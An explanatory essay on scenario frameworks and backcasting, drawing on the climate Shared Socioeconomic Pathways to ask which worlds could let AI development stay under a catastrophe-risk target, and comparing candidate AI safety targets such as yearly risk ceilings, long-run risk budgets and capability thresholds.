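# Scenario frameworks for AI development that meets a safety target

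## What a scenario framework is and what it can show about a target

A scenario framework is an organised set of possible futures. The people who build one describe each future as a story, usually attach numbers to it with a model, and compare the results to find out which conditions would allow a chosen target to be met. Climate research has relied on such frameworks for years, with a limit on global warming as the target. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, covered 900 scenarios for cutting emissions in its fifth assessment report, according to the IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*.

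A similar question for AI is in what kind of world developers could build far more capable systems while the chance of a disaster stays below a stated limit. There appears to be no agreed framework for answering it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standard frameworks. The think tank does not claim that its own method would work for anyone else. The parts of a framework exist, but they are scattered across collections of AI stories, data on computing power, equations that relate the speed of development to risk, and a few plans that start from a safe outcome. People built these parts for different purposes, and whether they can be combined is an open question.

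### Scenario, forecast, driver, narrative, pathway

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, not necessarily the likely one. The IPCC's glossary, *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, requires internally consistent assumptions about the main driving forces and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In *Political-Military Scenarios*, a talk on war games, DeWeerd (1967) ruled out great unexplained leaps, "uninvented weapons" and inner contradictions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios for AI: states agree on a global halt to dangerous AI development; the United States runs a national project and comes to dominate the world; private companies continue developing AI with little government intervention; or states keep each other's AI at safe levels by threatening sabotage.

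A *forecast* states what its author expects to happen, with a probability or a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, with people directing and checking.) The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These events sound similar, but their median dates are 69 years apart, so a forecast is of little use unless the reader knows exactly which event it refers to.

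A *driver* is a quantity or condition whose course over time affects the outcome. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine drivers, each with a threshold that determines whether it is true or false in a given future. "Automated AI R&D" is true once AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" is true once at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold.

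The *narrative* is the part of a scenario that explains in words why the drivers move together. The same think tank excluded every future in which the US and China enter an AI arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority before it produced gains from automated research. This reasoning is part of the narrative, and writing it down lets readers dispute it, for example by pointing out that governments have raced for smaller gains.

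A *pathway* describes how the main quantities in a scenario change over time. In an invented example, the computing power behind the largest AI model quadruples every year until 2029, then stays flat under a treaty while better algorithms keep increasing what each chip can do. Climate researchers often use "pathway" and "scenario" interchangeably, which can confuse newcomers to their papers.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

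Scenario work began with defence analysts. According to the management magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn started telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. A French school formed at the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, and Harvard Business Review (2013) describes it as more concerned with what should happen. The Americans treated a scenario as a sequence of events. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines it as a hypothetical chain of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, not as a "predictive device". In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric began using scenarios to describe alternative end states, with less attention to the steps leading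 there, according to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014). Wilson's team also gave its futures rough probabilities, which Wack's did not. Shell's version spread furthest. A US government report cited by Harvard Business Review estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process.

Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, describes an early trial at Shell's French company around 1970 that went badly. The planners crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four futures. The grid led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. A later and better set also failed, because Shell's top managers could see no action to take from it. Wack concluded that the uncertainties had not been analysed enough, and sent the planners back to study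 the interests of oil producers, consumers and companies. The French grid also left out anything Shell could choose, a gap that matters for any framework built around a target.

### Exploring futures and aiming at one

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a specific target. Forecasts cover what will happen, and exploratory scenarios, like Wack's or those of the Centre for Future Generations, cover what can happen. *Backcasting* is the method for targets. It starts from a wanted outcome and works out what must happen before it. John Robinson coined the name in 1982 for a method of energy planning, and credited Amory Lovins's energy studies of the 1970s with the idea. Backcasting suits targets that lie well off the present trend, because extending the trend would not lead to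 them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its best-known story, *AI 2027*, a "descriptive forecast". In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group announced that its next large project would be a prescriptive story about roughly how the US government should act while AI capabilities rise steeply.

Testing a target starts with exploring which worlds might come about. In climate research, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) lay out these worlds. The next step is to look within each world for a course of action that meets the target.

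### When a target is reachable

Sarma and colleagues explain why forecasts alone are not enough. A decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a given action would change that probability. The decision-maker needs to know the risk under each action in each world.

In symbols, let *x* be the world one finds oneself in, meaning everything relevant that the person choosing cannot choose. Let *p* be a course of action from the list of allowed ones, where "allowed" can cover what is lawful, affordable and technically possible. Write *r(x, p)* for the risk that results and *T* for the target. Then *T* is reachable in *x* if at least one allowed *p* gives

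*r(x, p) ≤ T*

If the list of actions is finite, this means finding the lowest risk that any action gives in *x* and checking whether it is at or below *T*.

A government whose companies lead in AI might set a target of at most a 2% chance of catastrophe over twenty years. It could either require safety tests before companies release a model, or cap the computing power used for training and invite foreign inspectors, in the hope that other states would do the same. The numbers below are invented.

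| World (*x*) | Tests before release | Cap with inspectors | Lowest risk | Is 2% reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating states | 4% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| Rival states | 6% | 9% | 6% | No |

If other states cooperate, they join the cap and risk falls to 1%. If they are rivals, they ignore it and overtake a country that has slowed its own companies, so the cap is worse than testing. The target can therefore be met only if other states cooperate. This is easy to see with two worlds, but with thousands of model runs, researchers need an automated search for the few conditions that separate success from failure, a technique called scenario discovery.

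The easiest way to misread even this small table is to take "reachable" to mean "likely". Suppose the government puts the chance of cooperation at one in ten. This doesn't change whether the target is reachable among cooperating states, because the formula doesn't include the chance of cooperation. But that chance matters a great deal to the government, which must act before it knows which world it is in. Averaged over the two worlds, the risk is 8.2% with the cap (a tenth of 1% plus nine tenths of 9%) and 5.8% with testing. A government that wants the lowest average risk will choose testing and miss the 2% target in both worlds. The cap has the lower average risk only when the chance of cooperation is above one half. So a target can be reachable in some world even though a sensible government, given what it knows, never takes the action that would reach it.

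The opposite mistake is to drop a world from the table because it seems improbable. DeWeerd retells a story from the memoirs of General Matthew Ridgway, who in 1940 wrote a war game that opened with a Japanese surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers thought it too unlikely to be a proper basis for an exercise, but Japan made such an attack the following year.

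### Conditions that nobody chooses

The government can't simply choose to cooperate, because its options are the table's columns and cooperation is a row. A plan that starts with the major powers agreeing to slow down assumes the better row. According to the AI Futures Project, AI policy proposals often do this. They assume an international agreement without considering that the states that signed it, which would otherwise be racing, are probably looking for ways to break out.

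The group caught a related mistake in its own work. Its draft had the US and China agreeing to pause before either built an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. The group noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology, like DeWeerd's uninvented weapons, did not exist. It revised an earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop the technology, and moved verification up its list of policy priorities. Backcasting is meant to work this way, by tracing a condition the scenario had taken for granted back to something a government could decide to fund.

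What counts as a condition depends on who is choosing. A treaty between the US and China belongs to *x* for an AI company, which can lobby for one but cannot sign it. For the two governments acting together, it belongs to *p*. Either government alone can only propose a treaty, so that should be the entry in the column, and the risk attached to it has to include the case where the other side refuses. Some conditions belong to *x* for everybody. One example, from the Centre for Future Generations' nine drivers, is whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Governments and companies can fund the search for such a method but cannot ensure that it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* handles conditions well because it examines what preconditions would make each of its four scenarios viable, and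 so treats them as things that still need explaining.

### Failing to find a way

The "No" in the table's bottom row is based on only two policies. A third policy might be for the government to pay for devices that let each side monitor the other's AI chips, and to propose a cap only once the devices work. If that brought the risk among rival states down to 2%, the "No" would become a "Yes", even though the rivals' attitude hadn't changed. Searching a longer list of actions can lower the smallest risk found but can never raise it. A single policy that meets the target therefore shows that the target is reachable within the model, but it could still be reachable however many policies fail, unless the list is complete, which a list of government policies never is.

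Showing that a target is impossible takes a different argument, one that covers actions nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the rivals' AI projects carried a 5% risk of catastrophe whatever this government did. Then none of its policies could bring the total risk below 5%, and it could not meet a 2% target. Wack's planners at Shell reasoned in a similar way about Iran. Under every scenario they had drawn up, the country's oil reserves ran down fast relative to its production. They could therefore conclude, without knowing which scenario would come true, that Iran would stop expanding output and push for higher prices.

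In practice people rarely have a proof of that kind and must judge how much evidence a failed search provides. The AI Futures Project says that if a policy's author cannot write a plausible scenario in which it solves the hard problems, "that's a big red flag", but that writing one is not enough to make the policy good. "Red flag" seems about right if the author looked hard and tried many variants, but too strong after only two attempts. Success should be discounted too, because a policy that meets the target on paper does so only under somebody's estimate of *r*, and there is no track record of AI catastrophes to check that estimate against.

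## How climate research tests which futures can meet a warming limit

Climate researchers have a much better estimate of *r* than AI researchers do. They have measured emissions, gas concentrations and temperatures for decades, and physics connects the three. The hard part is modelling the society that produces the emissions. Around 2010, they began building a framework to combine two kinds of work. Climate scientists simulated the climate under a few fixed levels of warming pressure, while economists and other social scientists described societies that might end up at those levels. The framework combines these in a grid, with societies along one side and limits on warming pressure along the other. To fill a cell, a modeller has to find a way for that society to meet that limit, and some cells are still empty.

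### Five societies without climate policy

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe five possible societies. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015), in *The roads ahead*, wrote the narratives by working backwards from two outcomes they wanted to vary. These were how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (mitigation) and how hard it would find it to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). They asked experts which social conditions raise or lower each difficulty, then combined the conditions into one narrative for each of the four combinations of high and low difficulty, and one for the middle. They liken this to backcasting, except that the end states need not be desirable.

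In SSP1, people gradually come to value well-being and the environment over material growth, and the difficulties of cutting emissions and of adapting to climate change are both low. In SSP3, nationalism and regional conflict lead governments to focus on their own food and energy security, education and technology suffer, and both difficulties are high. SSP4 is a divided world where a rich, well-connected minority runs a high-tech economy and could switch to clean energy fairly easily, while poorer people have few ways to protect themselves from a harsher climate. In SSP5, markets, schooling and technology make most countries rich enough to adapt, but their growth depends on coal, oil and gas, which makes emissions hard to cut. SSP2 roughly continues past trends, and both difficulties are moderate.

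O'Neill and colleagues left both climate policy and climate change out of all five narratives. If SSP1 included a carbon tax, nobody could tell how much of its low emissions came from the society and how much from the tax. In the notation used earlier, a narrative describes *x* and leaves *p* for a later step.

### From stories to numbers

Computer models need numbers for quantities such as the world's demand for electricity and rice, which a story about nationalism does not provide. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers translated the stories into numbers. Groups of five to ten experts first wrote tables that restated each narrative in modellers' terms, such as fast or slow progress in a given technology.

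Demographers then projected each country's population from assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling. Schooling matters because better-educated women tend to have fewer children. In 2100, the world has about 7 billion people in SSP1 and SSP5, but 12.6 billion in SSP3. In SSP2, population peaks at 9.4 billion. By 2050, the average education level in SSP1 and SSP5 is about the same as Europe's today. In SSP3 and SSP4, it rises only a little, then declines slightly late in the century.

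Three teams projected GDP, and the project adopted one team's figures as the standard. Average income in 2100 approaches $140,000 a year in SSP5 and stays around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. These figures leave out damage from climate change, so incomes in SSP5 keep rising regardless of how much the planet warms. The narratives also don't treat AI as a separate driver.

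Six research groups fed the projections into integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and land use in one set of equations. Broadly, each model calculates how much energy and food the projected population will demand at the projected income, selects the fuels, power plants and farmland to supply them, and adds up the emissions. Three of the models, AIM/CGE from Japan, GCAM from the United States and IMAGE from the Netherlands, move forward one period at a time. The other three, MESSAGE-GLOBIOM from Austria, REMIND-MAgPIE from Germany and WITCH-GLOBIOM from Italy, optimise the whole century at once, which assumes that investors in 2020 know the prices of 2080.

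For each SSP, the project picked one model's run as the "marker", the version it recommends to researchers who can't use every model's version. Riahi and colleagues warn that a marker is not a median or a best estimate. They prefer that researchers use as many versions of each SSP as possible, because that is the only way to see how much of a result comes from the society the SSP describes and how much from the model.

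### A limit in watts per square metre

The modelling groups needed a limit they could use in their models, so they chose radiative forcing. This is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the Earth's energy balance compared with pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A simple climate model called MAGICC converts the emissions from each group's model into gas concentrations, then forcing, then a range of possible temperatures. A forcing of 2.6 W/m² in 2100 corresponds to a greater than 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

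No society in the scenarios gets near 2.6 W/m² without new climate policy. Forcing in 2100 is about 5.0 W/m² in SSP1, 6.5 in SSP2 and 7.2 in SSP3. The full range of runs extends to 8.7, and only SSP5 reaches the top of that range. Even without climate policy, low-carbon sources supply about 30% of SSP1's energy by 2050, up from 17% worldwide in 2010, but meeting the 2.6 limit takes about 60%.

Modellers meet the warming limit by putting a price on emissions and raising it until forcing in 2100 falls far enough. How well a carbon price works depends on who applies it, so Riahi and colleagues added policy assumptions to each society. In SSP1 and SSP4, the whole world cooperates from 2020. In SSP2 and SSP5, regions move to a common policy between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, richer regions join between 2020 and 2040 and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050, and almost nobody manages to control emissions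 from farming and deforestation.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, which the first set of runs had not covered. To cover the lower figure, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues (2018), in *Scenarios towards limiting global mean temperature increase below 1.5 °C*, asked the same six groups to bring forcing in 2100 down to 1.9 W/m², which gives about a 66% chance that warming in 2100 is below 1.5°C. They also chose 1.9 because they wanted a world at least 0.3°C cooler than in the 2.6 W/m² scenario, so that the difference would be statistically detectable over at least half of the world's land.

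### Which societies could meet the limit

The counts below come from Riahi and colleagues and from Rogelj and colleagues. They differ because some groups modelled only three of the five societies.

| Society | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Models that met 2.6 W/m² | Models that met 1.9 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
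| SSP3, regional rivalry | High | None | None (only one tried) |
| SSP4, inequality | Low | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled growth | High | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In SSP3, a world of regional rivalry, several conditions together make even the looser limit of 2.6 W/m² impossible to meet. SSP3 has the most people to feed, and its farms are unproductive, so cropland and pasture spread into forests. Energy efficiency improves more slowly than in the past. Countries prefer fossil fuels, some clean technologies never become available, and climate policy stays fragmented until 2050. Energy crops, which help in other scenarios, make things worse in SSP3 because they compete with food for scarce land. Three groups found that they could not meet 2.6 W/m² in SSP3, so they did not try 1.9.

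SSP4 was designed as an unequal world where cutting emissions is easy, and modest cuts are easy because the high-tech sector can build clean power stations on a large scale. Deeper cuts require changes that a small elite cannot make for everyone else, such as stopping deforestation in poor countries and changing how billions of people use energy. Rogelj and colleagues report that in at least one model, the remaining emissions from deforestation were enough on their own to prevent SSP4 from meeting the 1.9 W/m² limit. This is a good reason to test several limits, since a tighter limit can be hard to meet even in a world where a looser one is easy.

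In SSP5, energy demand more than triples over the century without climate policy. Some emissions remain at any carbon price, and models have to offset them by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Whether a model can meet a warming limit in SSP5 therefore depends mostly on how much removal it allows and whether it has clean replacements for the dirtiest technologies.

The models often disagree about which futures can meet a limit and at what cost. WITCH-GLOBIOM met the 1.9 limit in the unequal world of SSP4 but not in the middle-of-the-road SSP2, while GCAM met it in SSP2 and SSP5 but not in SSP4. For the 2.6 limit, the average carbon price over the century is about $9 a tonne in the SSP1 marker and $25 in the SSP5 marker, but within SSP2 alone it ranges from $10 to $110 depending on the model. These averages look small because they are discounted at 5% a year, so a price of $1,000 in 2100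 counts for only about $12 in 2010. Each cell has only one to six models, so a result such as "1 of 3" is weak evidence. The counts may also be biased, because the participants were the groups that were able to take part. The results for SSP1 and SSP3 seem solid, but the order of the three in between could easily change with a different handful of models.

Riahi and colleagues chose policy assumptions mainly to reinforce the difficulty already assigned to each society, so SSP3 got the weakest policies as well as the worst starting point. That makes a coherent story, since hostile states probably wouldn't agree on a carbon price, but it moves part of *p* into *x*. Because the grid pairs each society with only one set of policy assumptions, it can't show how much of SSP3's difficulty comes from poverty and slow technology and how much from late cooperation. Testing whether an unexpected treaty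 would let SSP3 meet the warming limit would require running SSP3 with SSP1's policies.

### What "infeasible" means in a model

When a model can't meet the limit, its operators record the run as infeasible. In five of the six models, this happens when the solver, a program that searches for a consistent set of prices and quantities, doesn't find one. For the sixth, IMAGE, the operators try 64 emission paths and record a failure if all of them miss the limit.

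Riahi and colleagues give three possible reasons for such a failure. The model may run out of ways to cut emissions, it may limit how fast new clean technology can spread, or the carbon price may climb so high that the equations no longer have a solution. The modellers set all of these limits, and sometimes a single one strongly affects the result. In IMAGE, for example, existing fossil-fuel plants are hard to close before the end of their working lives. With a carbon tax rising to about $1,000 a tonne by 2100, the lowest forcing it could reach in SSP2 was 2.15 W/m². That is much closer to 1.9 than to the 6.5 of a world without climate policy, but the table counts it as a failure just like those in SSP3.

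An empty cell means that one group, using one list of technologies and one set of limits on the speed of change, found no pathway that meets the warming limit. A longer list of technologies might change that result. Rogelj and colleagues note that the cost of renewable energy fell faster than even the optimistic scenarios of twenty years earlier had assumed. Counting an unworkable pathway as feasible is at least as easy a mistake to make. The runs assume broad public acceptance and little political inertia, so legislatures may reject a pathway that works in a model. Riahi and colleagues prefer to interpret infeasibility as a sign of higher risk, and Rogelj and colleagues interpret the share of models that succeed in a similar way.

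Later researchers have tried to score feasibility rather than give a yes or no. In *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, Brutschin and colleagues (2021) took scenarios from the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C that had already met the limit in the models and checked them against 24 indicators. The indicators cover geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional obstacles. For each one, they used past experience and the research literature to set thresholds above which a change looks worryingly fast or large. A main concern was whether governments have the institutional capacity to cut emissions as fast as the models assume. They also found that early cuts are more disruptive at first, while delay causes larger and longer-lasting problems later in the century. The thresholds are judgement calls, but they are explicit, so critics can change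 them and see how the results differ.

### Implausible baselines and carbon removal

Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, attacks the starting points. He splits emissions into three factors:

*emissions = population × (GDP / person) × (emissions / GDP)*

He then projects each factor from its own history. In his central case, forcing reaches about 6.5 W/m². To find the edges of the plausible range, he sets all three factors to their 1st or 99th percentile, which gives about 4.5 and 7.0. He thinks none of the five SSPs combines population, income and technology in a way that is believable given history. He also objects that the stories are arbitrary. For example, they pair inequality with easy emission cuts and difficult adaptation, though one can imagine an unequal world with the opposite pattern. And because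 the IPCC attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, a one-in-a-billion world could get as much attention as the most likely one.

Welch's forcing figures differ less from those of the SSPs than his language suggests. His central case matches the SSP2 marker almost exactly. SSP1 falls inside his range, SSP3 is just above it, and SSP5 is the clear outlier. Riahi and colleagues noted that forcing as high as 8.5 W/m² arises only under a narrow set of circumstances. Welch's table of SSP incomes also appears to contain an error. It lists an average income of $13,000 in 2100 for SSP1, below the $20,000 for SSP3, although Riahi and colleagues describe SSP3 as the poorest of the five.

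Welch's complaint that the stories are arbitrary has a fairly good answer. O'Neill and colleagues were looking for one believable route to each corner of the square, and never claimed that inequality must lead to SSP4's corner. But Welch is right about how people misuse the stories. A reader who sees low emissions paired with sustainability may conclude that the world needs a change of values, when faster technical progress might do just as well. The grid shows that SSP1's conditions are enough to meet the limit in these models, but not that they are necessary.

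The lack of probabilities matters more for some uses than for others. A coastal planner can learn more about what to prepare for from Welch's three-factor projection than from five unweighted scenarios. The projection is less useful for studying what happens if states stop cooperating, because cooperation isn't one of its three factors. A researcher who finds SSP5 very improbable can still learn from SSP3 that fragmented policy and weak technology together make 2.6 W/m² unattainable.

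Carbon removal is a more serious worry because it affects the runs that meet the limit. The forcing limit applies only in 2100, so a model can allow emissions to stay too high for decades and make up for it later, mainly by growing plants, burning them for energy or turning them into fuel, and burying the carbon dioxide. Minimising discounted costs favours this delay, because a cost in 2080 counts for little today. The thirteen successful 1.9 W/m² runs remove between 150 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in this way over the century, about 4 to 30 years of emissions at the level of the late 2010s. Their median warming peaks between 1.5°C and 1.8°C before falling.

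Critics say that this keeps the limit reachable on paper by relying on a technology that nobody has built at anything like the necessary scale, and that might take land away from food and wildlife. Rogelj and colleagues reply that these amounts were the cheapest option in the models, and that no runs were designed to minimise removal. The models also included few other ways of removing carbon, such as machines that capture it directly from the air. By 2050, most of the runs remove less than 6 billion tonnes a year by this method, within the 2 to 11 billion judged possible in separate assessments, although one SSP5 run needs 16 billion. SSP1 needs much less because its people use less energy and eat less meat. The reply seems to answer the critics for SSP1, where removal looks more like a choice than a necessity, but not for SSP5, where the limit would probably be out of reach without very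 large removals.

### The 1.5°C limit in 2026

In all thirteen successful runs, emissions start falling in 2020 and reach between 19 and 49 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year (counted as carbon dioxide) by 2030. Actual emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, according to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP concluded that global warming, averaged over several decades to smooth out single hot years, will exceed 1.5°C, very likely within the next decade. Warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies.

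The limit is almost certainly out of reach if temperature must never exceed it, but if it applies only to the end of the century, it can still be met in UNEP's scenario of rapid cuts starting immediately. In that scenario, warming goes about 0.3°C over the limit and then returns to it, again with the help of carbon removal. Rogelj and colleagues declined to say whether such an overshoot is consistent with the Paris Agreement, because they considered the question political. The starting date is also part of *x*, so a cell that modellers filled in 2018, for a world that began serious cuts in 2020, may be empty for a world that begins in 2026.

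Van Vuuren and colleagues designed the scenarios for the next international round of climate simulations, and they narrowed the range at both ends. They judge that the old high-emission case, SSP5 with 8.5 W/m², has become implausible because renewables are cheaper, some climate policy exists and emissions have grown more slowly than in that scenario. At the low end, they found that many of the old paths no longer match what happened after 2020. The new set includes one path that keeps the overshoot of the warming limit as small as still seems plausible, and another that overshoots further and relies on more carbon dioxide removal afterwards. Comparing them lets climate scientists study the effects of returning to the limit late rather than early.

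### Why the method worked

The grid depends first on a target that the people involved accept. Nearly every government signed the Paris Agreement, so modellers did not have to defend 1.5°C or 2°C before starting work. But the agreement set only a temperature, and modellers had to add a date (2100) and a probability (about two in three) before a run could pass or fail. The argument about overshoot exists because a run that exceeds the limit earlier in the century can still pass if it is judged only in 2100.

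People can also measure the outcome. Thermometers and satellites will eventually show whose temperature projections were right, and researchers can already check the models' starting points. The models put global carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 at 35 to 40 billion tonnes, within the range of 34 to 41 billion that independent estimates support.

The climate's response to emissions is uncertain, but within known bounds. One standard measure is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise. In the version of MAGICC that Rogelj and colleagues used, the median is 1.7°C, with a 90% range of 1.2°C to 2.4°C. Because every group's emissions went through MAGICC, a tonne of carbon dioxide had the same effect in all six studies. The disagreements about SSP2 and SSP4 were therefore about energy, land and policy, and the groups could trace them to particular assumptions, such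 as how early a coal plant can close.

The six modelling groups used the same projections of population and economic growth for each society. If each group had made up its own version of a world of regional rivalry, nobody could have told whether their results differed because of the models or because of the assumptions. The common projections removed most of that doubt. Riahi and colleagues also published the data and modelling instructions so that another group could run the same five societies and add its results to the grid.

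## What could serve as a safety target for AI

AI has no agreed safety limit comparable to the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the companies did not specify whether the thresholds would measure a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or something else.

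Four kinds of target seem worth testing:

- a ceiling on the yearly probability of catastrophe
- a budget for the total probability over a longer period
- a rule that no AI system passes a capability threshold before matching safeguards exist
- a named outcome to avoid, such as loss of human control

A scenario framework needs a target that people can measure, add up across every company and country that contributes to the risk, and check early enough to act on a breach. The limit on global warming meets all three requirements fairly well, but each candidate target for AI fails at least one.

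### A ceiling on the yearly probability

Regulators already set limits on the risk from dangerous technologies. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For any one member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collected these figures, found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying would not settle the limit for AI, because the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies between industries and countries by a factor of 100,000.

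The main weakness of a risk ceiling is that risk is hard to measure. There is little data from past AI incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A company that has to stay under the ceiling also benefits from a low estimate of its risk.

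In theory, it is easy to add up the risks from different companies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with published frameworks for catastrophic risk. If each ran a 0.1% risk every year, independently of the others, the world would face a risk of about 1.2% a year. Risks from different kinds of accident also need to be added up. American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall limit hardly changed, but anyone who compared 30 with 100 would have thought it had become much looser.

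A risk ceiling also needs a time period and a baseline. Twelve months suits a company's planning, but a biological weapon might take several years to build, and a twelve-month period would then miss it. Regulators might set the baseline so that they count only the risk a model adds to what rivals' models will cause anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

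### A budget for the total

A small yearly risk can add up to a large one over a century. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the total risk is about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% over a century requires a constant rate of about 0.01% a year, a hundred times lower.

The total looks very different if the rate falls. Let *h* be the hazard rate at the start, meaning the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, and suppose it halves smoothly every *H* years. Added up over all future time, the yearly rates come to *hH* / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69, and the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is

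*total risk = 1 − e^(−hH / ln 2)*

If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the annual rates add up to 14.4% over all future time, which gives a total risk of about 13%.

| Yearly risk at the start | What happens to it | Total after 20 years | Total after 100 years | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays constant | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Stays constant | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |
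| 1% | Halves every ten years | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% | Falls to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on | 10% | 21% | 100% |
| 1% | Halves every eight months | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two paths that reach a total risk of 10% after twenty years look almost the same until then. Annual risk keeps falling on both, but on one it falls so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain. A long-run target therefore constrains how fast annual risk falls as well as its level. When annual risk starts at 1%, total risk can stay within 1% only if the annual rate halves about every eight months. If halving takes ten years, the starting rate has to be about 0.07%. Economists have tried to model what makes the rate fall.

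A risk budget is easier to divide among companies than a risk ceiling. The earlier target of 2% over twenty years allows about 0.1% a year for the whole world, or 0.008% for each of twelve companies if split equally. If every company treated 0.1% as its own annual allowance, the twenty-year total would be about 21%. The end date also matters, because a government that renews the 2% budget every twenty years accepts a risk of almost 10% over a century.

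The problem with a risk budget is that nobody can measure how much of it has been used, whereas a country can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide it has emitted. A decade without an AI catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if the risk is 1% a year, and a 99.9% chance if it is 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore provide very little evidence about which risk level is correct.

### Safeguards before capabilities

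Companies mostly use the third kind of target, a rule about capabilities, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2024. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, such as the steps from a model's advice to the release of a biological weapon. It would set the capability threshold at the point where the risk becomes unacceptable without further safeguards. They wanted risk estimates to inform where the threshold is set, but not to be the only basis for it, at least until the estimates improve.

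European law works in a similar way. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that is easy to apply but only loosely related to risk. The Act requires safety measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but sets no acceptable probability. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds detail but leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step for deciding whether a "systemic risk", the Act's term, is acceptable. It has tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

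OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI had to apply this definition in August 2026, when a model called Astra did well enough in early tests that the company said it could not "rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors. On 1 September, in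 *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that the model was Critical. When testing lags behind training, it seems right to treat a threshold as crossed if the developer can't rule that out.

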